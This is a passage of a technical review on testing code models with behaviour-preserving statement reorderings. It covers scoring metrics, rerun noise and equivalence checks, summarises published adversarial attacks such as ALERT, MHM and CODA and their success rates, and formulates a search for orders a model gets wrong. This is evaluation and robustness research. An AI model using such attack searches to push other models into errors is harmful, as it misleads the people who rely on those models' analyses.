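Swapping the two assignments moves the bug from line 2 to line 3. Scoring with the old answer key marks the correct answer, "line 3", as wrong and gives credit to a model that always answers "line 2". Let π(i) be the new line number of the code that was on line i, so here π(2) = 3. If the right answer was line y, it becomes line π(y). The generator should record π while it builds the variant, because matching lines by their text afterwards doesn't work if the program contains the same line twice.

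Output prediction needs no such correction. For the list `[2, 4]`, the original and the variant both return 2.0. But this only holds for questions about the program as a whole. If the tester asks for the value of `total` after line 2 has run, it is 6 in the variant but has not yet been assigned in the original.

Security labels can change even when outputs don't. Take a program that erases a secret key from memory and then waits for a message that has nothing to do with the key:

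```python
wipe(key)
reply = wait_for_reply()
```

Swapping these lines doesn't change any output, but it keeps the key in memory during the wait, when an attacker with access to that memory could read it. The label "not vulnerable" may therefore be correct only for the first version.

In authorship attribution, a model names the programmer who wrote a piece of code. Statement order can reflect a programmer's habits, so the model has good reason to use it as evidence. A reordering that makes the model name the wrong programmer may be a successful attack, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the program.

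For summaries, Du and colleagues use the same rule as Duan and colleagues, under which an attack succeeds if the new summary has a BLEU-4 score of zero. The plain form of BLEU-4 is zero whenever the summary shares no run of four words with the reference. Suppose the reference is "returns the largest value in the list". If a model's summary changes from "returns the largest value in an array" to "finds the maximum element of a list", the score falls to zero even though the new summary is correct.

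Du and colleagues report average success rates, across five attacks and three models, of 52% for summarisation, 24% for clone detection and 23% for vulnerability detection. They conclude that models are less robust when they generate text. But some of the difference may come from how the tasks are scored. The three models' summaries of unmodified programs scored only 15 to 19 points out of 100 on BLEU-4, so they had little overlap with the reference summaries to lose. An attack on a classifier counts only if it changes the label.

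### A right answer on the original

Suppose a detector calls a safe function vulnerable, then calls it safe after a reordering. The change adds to the flip rate, but the reordered function isn't an adversarial example because the new answer is right. Du and colleagues skip every program that the model originally misclassified. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) do the same in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*.

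A right answer can still be a lucky guess. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to say whether C functions contain vulnerabilities. It was right 63.76% of the time. As a rough model, suppose it knew the answer for a share k of the functions and guessed the rest with even odds. Then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.6376,

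which gives k ≈ 0.28. On these assumptions, 57% of its right answers would be lucky guesses, and even a harmless change to the text could easily turn a guess the other way.

Yang and colleagues attacked this model with ALERT, their method for renaming variables, and succeeded on 53.62% of the functions it had classified correctly. Du and colleagues used ALERT on a CodeBERT model that detected vulnerabilities in a set of Java test programs with 98.70% accuracy, and the attack succeeded only 4.23% of the time. The two datasets also differ in language and difficulty, so luck is only one possible explanation for the gap. Still, the comparison shows that an attack's success rate means little without the model's accuracy on the original programs. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in output prediction, since a model is unlikely to guess a number or a long string correctly.

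### A wrong answer that repeats

Many language models pick each word at random according to probabilities they compute, so the same question about the same program can get different answers. Suppose a model is right in 90% of runs whatever the order of the statements. A tester who asks once about each original and once about each variant will find that 10% of the originally correct answers become wrong through rerun noise alone.

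Searching for an order that the model gets wrong makes the problem worse. If the model makes a random error in 10% of runs and the tester tries k variants of one program, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 88% for 20 variants. Du and colleagues allowed up to 500 variants per program in one of the attacks they compared. This is harmless for a classifier that always gives the same label to the same text. But with a chatbot that makes a random error in only 1% of runs, a search through 500 variants would find a "failure" more than 99% of the time.

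The tester can tell the two apart by running the model several times on both the original and the variant. Suppose the model is right in 10 out of 10 runs on the original and 6 out of 10 on the variant. If order made no difference, the chance that all four wrong answers would come from the variant is C(10,4)/C(20,4), or about 4%. If the tester found the variant by searching for one that produced a wrong answer, this calculation needs new runs, because counting the run from the search would bias the result.

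### Ways to check that behaviour stayed the same

The table lists six ways to check a reordering, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Check | What a variant that passes has | A bad reordering that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Correct grammar | `print(x)` moved above `x = 5` in Python |
| Compilation | Consistent names and types, as far as the language enforces them | `x = 5;` and `x = 7;` exchanged |
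| Same statements, with every known dependence in order | Equal behaviour, if the dependence graph is complete | `a = next_id()` and `b = next_id()` exchanged, when the graph omits the counter inside `next_id` |
| Test suite | The same test results | Two log messages exchanged, when no test reads the log |
| Differential execution | The same behaviour on every input tried | A swap that matters for one input in a million |
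| Equivalence proof | Equal behaviour on every input that the proof covers | A swap that matters only after more loop passes than the proof covers |

Compilation is a stronger check in some languages than in others. A Java compiler rejects a method that reads a local variable before giving it a value, but Python's compiler catches little beyond syntax errors.

To catch accidental edits, the tester counts how often each statement occurs before and after reordering and checks that the counts match. This is especially useful when a language model writes the variants. The tester has to compare the counts separately for each block, because moving a line out of the body of an `if` doesn't change the counts for the whole file, but the line then runs even when the condition is false. The counts don't reflect order, so the tester also has to check the dependences.

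The same comparison shows whether a published "reordering" really is one. In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) tested a vulnerability detector on four kinds of change. They describe one of these, listed under "Statement Reordering", as moving a function's code into a separate function. That adds a definition and a call, and the moved statements can keep their original order. On one of their datasets, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.62 to 0.675 after this change. Because the experiment measured the effect of moving code into a separate function, the increase isn't evidence that reordering helps the detector.

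Dependence checks and test runs find different mistakes, so neither can replace the other. Consider these two lines:

```python
a[i] = 0
b = a[j]
```

The order of the two lines matters only if `i` equals `j` and the element isn't already zero. A cautious dependence analysis keeps them in order because both use `a`. If a tester instead runs both versions on 1,000 random inputs, with `i` and `j` each drawn from a thousand positions in a list without zeros, there is a 37% chance that `i` and `j` never match. By contrast, an analysis that doesn't look inside `next_id` can miss the dependence between the two calls in the table, but a single run reveals it if the tester compares `a` and `b`.

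*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* accepts a change if every test in the project has the same outcome as before. Tests compare a program's results with what its developers expected, so this check can miss a change from one wrong result to another, because both fail the test. It also misses any change to code that no test runs. Deliberately introducing a harmful reordering can show how much a test suite detects. If every test still passes, the suite provides little evidence about that part of the program.

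Differential execution runs both programs on the same inputs and checks that their outputs are identical, so it needs no expected results. *Auto-SPT* (2025) describes this as a common way to test for equivalence. The tester also has to record exceptions and side effects, and to hold constant anything that would otherwise vary between runs, such as the clock or random numbers.

Some testers check the tool that changes the programs rather than each changed program. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a system that tries each automatically written transformation on sample programs with predictable outputs, and discards it if any sample's behaviour changes. This saves work when a transformation will produce thousands of variants. However, a transformation that preserves the samples' behaviour can still change the behaviour of code with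 features the samples lack.

An equivalence proof can cover all inputs. For short pieces of code, the tester can translate both versions into formulas and use a program called a solver to search for an input on which they differ. For the two list accesses above, a solver would find one by setting `i` equal to `j`. If it can show that no such input exists, the two versions are equivalent. Loops are harder to check, and many tools cover only a fixed number of passes. A proof also depends on how accurately the formulas describe the language. If they leave out exceptions, for instance, a swap that changes which error the program raises may pass the check.

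### What happened when researchers reused published transformations

Published tools for changing code don't always preserve its behaviour. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found this in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* while trying to improve vulnerability detectors. They wanted to show a detector several equivalent versions of a function and combine its answers, for example by majority vote, and hoped to produce those versions with transformations from earlier work.

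They found 94 different transformations in 28 publications. Renaming variables was the most common, appearing in 25 publications, while five publications reordered statements. They wanted to apply the transformations to Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions. Nine publications didn't share their code, and seven of the other 19 had tools that worked on C or C++. They then left out publications with only one transformation, since setting up a code repository for it wasn't worth the effort. This left four publications, with 39 transformations they could apply to Devign.

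The researchers applied each of the 39 transformations to functions from Devign and examined up to 20 results for each by hand. They excluded any transformation if even one result behaved differently from the original function, which left 16 transformations.

Hort and colleagues report that all 23 excluded transformations changed semantics. Under their rule, this means that each produced at least one bad result, which a transformation can do even if it works on most functions. One of the errors they describe came from moving a variable's definition into a loop. A simplified case looks like this:

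```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 1;
```

If the definition of `i` moves into the first loop, the second loop refers to a variable that no longer exists. The same change works in a function with only one loop. They also found that some Devign functions contain assembly code, which one of the renaming tools didn't take into account. They suggest the original publications missed such cases because those publications used different datasets.

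Hort and colleagues couldn't use some transformations for reasons unrelated to broken semantics. Devign contains only single functions, but some tools for disguising a program's author need a second file whose style they can copy, and other transformations add imports or require a whole file with several functions. The researchers discuss these problems separately and don't give them as reasons for excluding any of the 23. At least 55 of the 94 transformations never reached the manual check, so the study doesn't show how many of those preserve behaviour.

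Some of the 16 that passed may also be unsafe. A transformation that breaks one function in ten has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of producing 20 good results in a row. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might find more faults. None of the 16 came from *NatGen*, in which Chakraborty and colleagues swap operands and the branches of conditionals.

Each function in the test set had 6.3 variants on average. The two detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, changed their prediction for 49% of the variants, with 25% going from vulnerable to safe and 24% the other way. This flip rate includes functions that the detectors got wrong at first. Guessing at random for each version would give about the same rate. The four transformations that applied to every function changed only spacing, comments and dead code.

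No combination of answers beat VulBERTa alone, which was right on 64.71% of the original functions. Taking a majority vote that included the variants lowered VulBERTa's accuracy to 51.43% and PLBART's from 61.79% to 48.13%. The best combination averaged the two detectors' predictions on the original functions and reached 62.52%. Hort and colleagues recommend a shared collection of transformations with proofs of correctness.

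### Whether the new order looks natural

A reordering can satisfy every condition so far and still look strange. These four lines calculate a tax and then write a greeting:

```python
subtotal = sum(prices)
tax = subtotal * 0.2
first = name.split()[0]
greeting = "Dear " + first
```

For valid prices and names, this order gives the same results:

```python
first = name.split()[0]
subtotal = sum(prices)
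greeting = "Dear " + first
tax = subtotal * 0.2
```

Few developers would mix two unrelated calculations like this. Researchers call the difference naturalness, and most work on it concerns new variable names.

Yang and colleagues argue that an adversarial example should look natural to people because people decide which code a project accepts. They cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects, where reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or for breaking coding conventions. In one of their examples, an earlier attack called MHM renames the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while their own attack, ALERT, renames it to `queue`.

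Four programmers judged naturalness by comparing 100 short C functions with versions altered by different attacks. The new names were highlighted, but the programmers didn't know which attack had produced which version. They rated the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). ALERT's names averaged 3.95. MHM's averaged 1.86 according to the paper's results section, but 2.18 according to its introduction.

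Tian and colleagues repeated this design with 450 pairs of programs and four other raters. Their own attack, CODA, scored about 4.5, as did ALERT, and a third attack, CARROT, scored 2.94. CODA changes loops and other structures before renaming variables. Tian and colleagues assumed that the structural changes don't affect naturalness and didn't have raters score them separately.

Ratings of the same attack can vary widely. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 whether each name suited its role and looked like the choice of an experienced programmer. GPT-4 gave ALERT's examples an average of 1.94 out of 5. The human raters saw different programs, so the gap in scores isn't necessarily a disagreement between human and machine judgement. But a naturalness score clearly depends on who gives it, what they are asked and which programs they see.

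Early work suggested that stronger attacks tend to produce less natural code, though not always. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, MHM had the highest average success rate, 57.83%, and its examples were among the least similar to the originals. ALERT's examples were among the most similar, but it succeeded only 20.32% of the time. However, CODA found 72.51% more faults than ALERT, and raters judged their examples about equally natural. All of these results come from small models that predate today's chatbots.

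Du and colleagues' comparison also included an attack that exchanges independent statements and makes seven other kinds of change, such as adding dead code and rewriting loops. This attack had the lowest average success rate, 12.12%, and succeeded less than 1% of the time on clone detection. The researchers suspect the clone detectors had already learned to handle such changes, because the pairs they were trained on differ in similar ways. The success rates don't isolate the effect of exchanging statements.

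Their measures of naturalness wouldn't work well for reordering. They used the share of names changed, the share of tokens changed, the number of character edits, and the similarity between CodeBERT's numerical representations of the two programs. A pure reordering changes no names, so it gets a perfect score on the first measure even if the result looks absurd. Ratings of variable names don't carry over to statement order either, so a study of reordering would have to ask programmers about the order itself.

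Researchers disagree about whether a test of understanding needs natural code at all. For renaming, one reason to require it, apart from realism, is that readers use names to infer what code is for, so a summary might reasonably change when the names do. This argument is much weaker for reordering, which leaves all the names in place.

Another reason is that models may do badly on any text unlike their training data, as Du and colleagues suggest in explaining MHM's success. A model that fails on the mixed-up tax and greeting lines might handle every order that developers actually use. But the program's meaning doesn't depend on how common its layout is, so a model that works out what each line does should handle both versions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* includes some changes that imitate ordinary editing, such as reordering operands,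 and others that add unnatural code as a stress test.

Whether an unnatural order counts depends on what the tester wants to claim. A failure on an unnatural order that preserves the program's behavior is evidence that the model doesn't reliably follow what the program does. To claim that the model will fail on everyday code, the tester needs orders that developers would write, and should report results for them separately.

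## Experiments with random reorderings inside one program

The simplest experiment takes programs that a model can answer questions about, reorders each one without looking at the model's answers, and asks the same questions again. Published studies of this kind report failure rates from 5% to 65%. The rates vary partly because the studies tested different models and partly because the researchers counted different things.

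### Scoring the answers

Suppose a tester asks a model what each of 200 programs prints, then swaps two independent statements in every program and asks again. These results are invented:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| Wrong before | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

Let N be the number of programs, B the number right before the swap, L the number lost (right before, wrong after) and G the number gained (wrong before, right after). Then

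accuracy change = (G − L) / N
flip rate = (L + G) / N
invariance failure = L / B

Accuracy falls from 75% to 74%. The flip rate is 46/200, or 23%, and invariance failure is 24/150, meaning that the model lost 16% of its right answers after the swaps. A tester who reported only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the swaps hardly mattered.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such cancellation from adding irrelevant statements to logic questions for GPT-5-mini. Right answers became wrong in 14.8% of cases and wrong answers became right in 14.6%, so the overall score barely changed.

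A fall in accuracy sets a minimum for how many right answers the model lost, but steady accuracy does not. If accuracy had dropped from 75% to 60%, the model would have lost at least 30 of its 150 right answers, so invariance failure would be at least 20%.

The flip rate above counts only changes between right and wrong. Some researchers count every change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. If the model gave a new wrong answer for 10 of the 28 programs in the bottom row, this flip rate would be 56/200, or 28%. The two rates differ more when a model is usually wrong on the original programs.

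A tester can also try several orders of each program and count the program as solved only if the model is right on all of them. Suppose two models are tested on ten orders of each program, and each is right 90% of the time. The first fails on every order of one program in ten, so it solves 90% of the programs by this stricter count. The second fails on one order of every program, so it solves none. The score therefore distinguishes a model that can't handle certain programs from one whose answer depends on the order.

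The stricter score falls as the tester adds orders. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each order would get all ten right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Two such scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of orders. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* applies the same kind of score to inputs instead of orders. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on a benchmark's original inputs, but right on every input tried for only 56% of the programs.

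Rerun noise affects all of these measures. Suppose the tester reruns the 150 programs that the model originally got right, without changing them, and the model gets 9 (6%) wrong. Then about 6 of the 16 points of invariance failure may be noise, which leaves about 10 points for the swap. Some loss is expected on a rerun because the model got some of the 150 right by luck. Likewise, some of the 50 wrong answers would become right on a rerun, so the 22 gains need the same correction.

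### What random orders can and can't show

If a tester draws valid orders of a program at random, the share the model gets wrong estimates its failure rate across all valid orders. This is the right figure for describing how a model handles a typical order or for comparing two models on the same orders. Random drawing also avoids the bias of picking an order because the model got it wrong.

Random orders can miss rare failures. A model that is right on 20 random orders of a program could still fail on as many as 14% of the valid orders, at 95% confidence. If it fails on 1% of them, ten random orders have less than a 10% chance of including a failure. Finding such orders requires a search guided by the model's answers.

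The size of the change also matters. Swapping two lines in a fifty-line function leaves the other 48 in place, so a model that handles single swaps may still fail on a fully shuffled function.

Several of the studies below applied every possible swap or reversed a list of operands instead of drawing orders at random. The model's answers still had no influence on the choice of order, so the results don't have the bias that a search would introduce. But a fixed rule can leave some orders untested. For example, reversing a condition with three operands tests only one of its five alternative orders.

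### Swapped statements in Java methods

Rabin's first trial in 2019 was too small to show which of its five changes mattered most. Two larger studies followed, first *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* and then *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020). Both had a model predict a Java method's name from its body.

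The earlier study tested code2vec and code2seq, and the later one added GGNN, a gated graph neural network. Code2vec and code2seq both work from paths through a method's syntax tree, but code2vec picks a complete name for the method from a list, while code2seq generates the name word by word. GGNN works on the tree itself, with extra connections that show, among other things, how data flows between parts of the program. The researchers trained each network separately on each of three collections of open-source projects, containing about 700,000, 4 million and 16 million methods.

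The researchers reordered a method by swapping two independent statements within a basic block, making a separate variant for each eligible pair. In the later study, 21,956 methods from the largest collection produced 74,973 variants. The result is close to what random single swaps would give, except that methods with many eligible pairs count more heavily.

Rabin and colleagues measured how often the predicted name changed at all. The table gives their averages over the three collections, weighted by the number of variants.

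| Change to the method | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent statements swapped | 65.4% | 43.3% | 29.0% |
| Variable renamed | 44.9% | 48.5% | 33.4% |
| True and false exchanged, with the code adjusted | 49.2% | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| `for` and `while` loops exchanged | 52.3% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
| `switch` rewritten as `if` | 38.4% | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Unused statement added | 33.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% |

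Of the six transformations, swapping statements changed code2vec's answers most often and GGNN's least often. It ranked fourth for code2seq. Whether statement order is a weak point therefore depends on how a network represents the program.

Rabin and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between code2vec and code2seq. A swap can reverse the direction of the paths that connect the two statements. In code2vec, each complete path has its own entry, with nothing to link it to the entry for its reverse. But code2seq processes each path node by node, once from each end, so a reversed path still resembles the original. They didn't test this explanation directly.

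A change of name is not necessarily a failure, though, because these networks were usually wrong before the swap. The researchers also published a breakdown of the changes, from which the other measures follow. For the networks trained and tested on the largest collection, the swaps had these effects:

| Network | Right before | Right after | Invariance failure | Any change of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
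| code2vec | 17.8% | 14.0% | 37% | 64.4% |
| code2seq | 15.5% | 16.2% | 14% | 41.9% |
| GGNN | 23.2% | 22.9% | 5% | 26.3% |

For all three networks, at least 85% of the changes in prediction were from one wrong name to another. Only 6.7% of the variants given to code2vec were adversarial examples, meaning that they turned a right answer wrong. That is still serious, because code2vec lost over a third of its right answers. The accuracy of code2seq rose slightly, even though the swaps turned one in seven of its right answers wrong.

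The same calculation for renaming gives an invariance failure of 17% for code2vec, 24% for code2seq and 5% for GGNN. A swap turned code2vec's right answers wrong about twice as often as renaming a variable did. For code2seq, renaming did this more often than a swap.

Method naming is an imprecise test of understanding. The researchers counted a predicted name as correct if it contained the same words as the developer's name, in any order. `compute` is therefore wrong for a method called `computeResult`, although it may be a good name. A swap that changes the prediction from `computeResult` to `compute` counts as turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

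In both studies, code2vec and code2seq changed their answers more often on longer methods, even though swapping two statements disturbs a smaller share of a long method. The later study found GGNN less sensitive to length. The researchers observed that methods with correct predictions seemed to be smaller and simpler, and that wrong predictions changed more readily than right ones. The networks may therefore have changed their answers more often on longer methods partly because they were more often wrong about them. Measuring invariance failure separately for each length would remove this effect.

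The number of swaps differed sharply between the two studies. The earlier one made 870,053 swapped variants and the later one only 128,853, although both made exactly the same number of variants for the other five changes in the table. A stricter test of independence would explain the drop. Both papers describe the rule as exchanging two independent statements, but this isn't enough if other statements stand between them:

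```java
a = 1;
b = a;
c = 2;
```

The first and third lines are independent of each other, but swapping them makes the second line read `a` before it gets its new value. The later study included a manual check of a sample of its variants. Change rates in the two studies were similar overall. On the largest collection, for example, swaps changed 57% of code2vec's answers in the earlier study and 64% in the later one. Any unsafe swaps in the earlier study therefore probably didn't cause the effect.

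### Mirrored comparisons and exchanged branches

Asking what a program returns avoids the problem of several acceptable names. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses this task with two sets of Python programs. The 479 problems from LiveCodeBench are based on code that people submitted to programming contests, and the 800 short functions from CRUXEval were generated by a language model.

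They made five kinds of change:

- renaming a variable
- mirroring a comparison
- exchanging the branches of an `if` statement
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop
- moving the last one or two passes of a loop into separate code after it

None of these changes swaps two independent statements. Mirroring a comparison is a pure reordering only for equalities, as when `x == 0` becomes `0 == x`. Mirroring other comparisons requires another edit to keep the program's behavior the same. Swapping branches does too, so the researchers put `not` in front of the condition.

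The researchers picked eligible statements at random and created up to two variants of each program for each kind of change, with at most one change per variant. They then ran the variants to check that the results were still as expected. The first version of the paper tested six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network): CodeGemma 7B, Granite Code 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, SemCoder 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. A later version added Qwen3-Coder 30B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

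The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench programs for which some of these models predicted the right output.

| Model | Original | Comparison mirrored | Branches exchanged | Variable renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 58.5% | 50.7% | 76.6% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0% | 48.9% | 40.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5% | 44.1% | 33.2% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 81.0% | 78.3% | 98.5% |
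| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |

Scores fell further on CRUXEval. GPT-5.2's score dropped from 86.0% to 47.9% with mirrored comparisons and to 52.9% with exchanged branches. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend heavily on how code is written.

The true falls may be smaller than this, because the percentages appear to be shares of all the programs in each benchmark. A program without any comparison has no mirrored variant, and if it stays in the total, it counts as a failure for every model. The results for moving loop passes fit this reading. GPT-5.2 scored 29.0% and Gemini 3 scored 29.6% on LiveCodeBench, while on CRUXEval they scored 23.0% and 24.4%. Two unrelated models would likely score this similarly if only about 30% of the first benchmark and 25% of the second contained a suitable loop. The renaming result also fits, since almost any function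 has a variable to rename and GPT-5.2's score didn't fall after renaming.

Using two variants may distort the figures in the other direction. If a program counts as solved when the model is right on either variant, the model gets a second chance that it didn't have with the original. This would help explain why renaming seemed to improve Qwen2.5-Coder by 14 points. The researchers also told most of the models when an answer was wrong and asked again, for up to five rounds.

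Even so, missing variants can't explain all of the losses if all the percentages use the same total. GPT-5.2 was right on mirrored versions of 81.0% of the LiveCodeBench programs, so at least that many had a mirrored version. Gemini 3 was right on only 76.0%, so at least 5% of the programs had a mirrored version that it failed on. It had been right on every original program, so each of these failures is a loss. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 7% for exchanged branches. Both minimums are much smaller than the drops in its accuracy, which were 24 and 28.6 points.

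*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) altered programs from the same two benchmarks, but none of its structural changes reorders statements. The closest is a set of 16 templates that rewrite the conditions of `if` and `while` statements in more complicated but equivalent forms. The study tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell by 1.63 points on average. The results for single models on one benchmark ranged from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 1.2.

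These rewrites do more than change an order, so they provide little evidence about reordering itself. But they make conditions harder to read than mirroring does, and most of the models were weaker than GPT-5.2. If mirroring a comparison really lowered GPT-5.2's score by 16 points on one benchmark and 38 on the other, one would expect these models to lose more than one or two points. Gains can offset losses in an average, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that missing variants account for much of GPT-5.2's drop.

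### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also asked each model to explain its prediction, and had experienced programmers judge the explanations for the LiveCodeBench programs. In the later version of the paper, three experts independently labelled every response with a right answer, without knowing which model had written it, and then settled any disagreements. They called the reasoning sound if it correctly described how the program turns its input into its output, and otherwise treated the right answer as a guess.

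By this standard, 55.1% of Llama 3.2's correct answers were guesses, as were 50.0% of Mistral's and 10.3% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. The share was 3.0% for Qwen3-Coder and 0.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The researchers warn that the three newest models may have been trained on LiveCodeBench, because it came out before they did.

These figures affect how to interpret invariance failure. A model can lose a right answer reached through faulty reasoning as easily as a lucky guess, so losing one is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to order in particular. To address this, a tester could also calculate invariance failure for only those programs where the model's explanation of the original was sound.

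The experts' labels may overstate how often the models reasoned soundly. The paper's appendix gives three examples of reasoning after feedback that the experts judged sound, and two contain errors. In one, the program counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. Llama 3.2 first answered 8, then changed its answer to 7, which is right. But its explanation leaves 3 out of the first range, so it lists only six numbers. In the other, the program checks whether `a` is made up of the first letters of "an" and "apple". Granite Code first answered `True`. After being told that this was wrong, it answered `False` and explained that the first letters are "an", when they are "aa". Because the question has only two possible answers, telling the model that it was wrong also revealed the right one.

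### Reversed conditions in hardware code

A study from September 2026 includes a plain reordering and reports all the counts needed to score it. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* concerns code that describes computer chips. Engineers check such code with assertions, statements of what must be true whenever a given condition holds. The model had to write one assertion for each assignment in a design, such as these two:

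```verilog
if (a && b) x = y;
else if (c) x = z;
```

The second assignment takes effect only when `c` is true and `a && b` is false. A correct assertion must include both conditions.

The study's first transformation, T1, reverses the operands in single-operator chains such as `a && b && c` and changes nothing else, including the order of statements. This reordering is fixed rather than random. The study compared T1 with renaming variables and with adding unnecessary parentheses.

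The test set contained 40 short designs, 38 of which had a condition to reverse. These 38 contained 280 assignments. The two models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, both in compressed versions that run on a laptop. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause differences between reruns.

A program scored the assertions by trying every combination of true and false for the variables in the condition. An assertion counted as correct if its condition was logically equivalent to the reference, so putting the operands in a different order did not lower the score.

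| Model and change | Before | After | Lost | Gained | Invariance failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, operands reversed | 70.0% | 67.1% | 19 | 11 | 9.7% |
| Qwen, variables renamed | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| Qwen, parentheses added | 69.8% | 58.6% | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek, operands reversed | 53.2% | 58.2% | 24 | 38 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek, variables renamed | 53.9% | 63.7% | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |
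| DeepSeek, parentheses added | 53.9% | 49.8% | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |

Reversing operands raised DeepSeek's accuracy by five points, but the model then failed on about one in six of the assertions it had originally got right. Someone who saw only the accuracy before and after might conclude that the reversal helped.

The uncertainty is large. A model writes all the assertions for one design in a single response, so one bad response can cause several losses. The study allowed for this by resampling whole designs 10,000 times and recalculating each figure. The 95% interval for invariance failure after reversing operands runs from 2.6% to 19.3% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 24.5% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accuracy change could lie between a fall of 5.2 points and a rise of 15.6, so the study doesn't establish that accuracy really rose, but the losses don't depend on whether it did.

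For both models, adding parentheses caused the most losses and reversing operands the fewest, although the intervals overlap. Adding parentheses does not move any operands, so the losses after a reversal may come from a general sensitivity to small changes in the text rather than from the change in order. Any experiment on reordering needs a comparison like this one. Rerunning the same text is not enough if the model always picks the most probable token, because the answer will be the same every time, even if a tiny edit would change it.

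The study's author also examined 30 of the losses by hand, five for each combination of model and change. In 28 the assertion was logically wrong, and in the other two the model had combined several assignments that the instructions told it to keep separate. In one case, after the operands inside one condition were reversed, Qwen made an error about the structure of the whole `if` statement by leaving out the requirement that an earlier condition be false. In the example above, the same error would be an assertion for the second assignment that mentions only `c`.

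### Swapped operands in proofs and reshuffled premises

The newest models in these experiments on code, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025. Two papers from October 2026 address related questions. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) applies operand swaps to programs written for a proof checker, software that confirms each step of a mathematical argument. One change replaces `A op B` with `B op A`, where the operator is addition, multiplication or a logical "and" or "or". Another inverts a condition and exchanges its branches. The method uses the program's text and a random seed to choose where to make a change, without using the specification or any proof. Established theorems guarantee that a swap preserves the program's meaning, which is much stronger evidence than passing tests. However, the experiment examines proofs written by language models.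 A proof can stop working because one of its steps relies on the exact form of an expression, so a broken proof is not equivalent to a wrong answer about what the program does.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses logic questions instead of code, but it separates the effect of order from the effect of wording. Reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. The rewriting involved converse phrasing, which turns "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", just as `a < b` can be rewritten as `b > a` by swapping the operands and reversing the operator. If code models behave the same way, results for mirrored comparisons overstate the effect of order alone.

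## Experiments that search for an order the model gets wrong

To find rare failures that random orders miss, a tester can keep trying orders until the model fails, using its earlier answers to choose what to try next. Let V be the set of valid orders of a program, Pᵥ the program written in order v, and p(y | Pᵥ) the probability that the model assigns to the right answer y. The search problem is to

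minimise p(y | Pᵥ) over all v in V.

If the model's top answer for the resulting program isn't y, the program is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) instead states the problem as choosing the valid changes that maximise the model's loss. The loss is usually −log p(y | Pᵥ), so the two versions have the same solution. Finding an exact solution is rarely practical, partly because there are typically very many valid changes.

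### When only the answer is visible

Many classifiers return a score for every label. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) calls a search score-based if it uses these scores and decision-based if it uses only the final label. If a swap lowers the correct label's score from 0.95 to 0.60, a score-based search can detect that the swap brought the model closer to an error. In a decision-based search, the swap appears to have no effect because the final label is still the same.

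With a chatbot that returns only text, the tester can estimate p(y | Pᵥ) by asking the same question m times and taking the fraction of right answers. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m). If the model is right 90% of the time, ten runs give a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would be hard to detect. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 225 runs for every order tried. Summaries need fewer runs, because their overlap with a reference summary gives a graded score from a single run.

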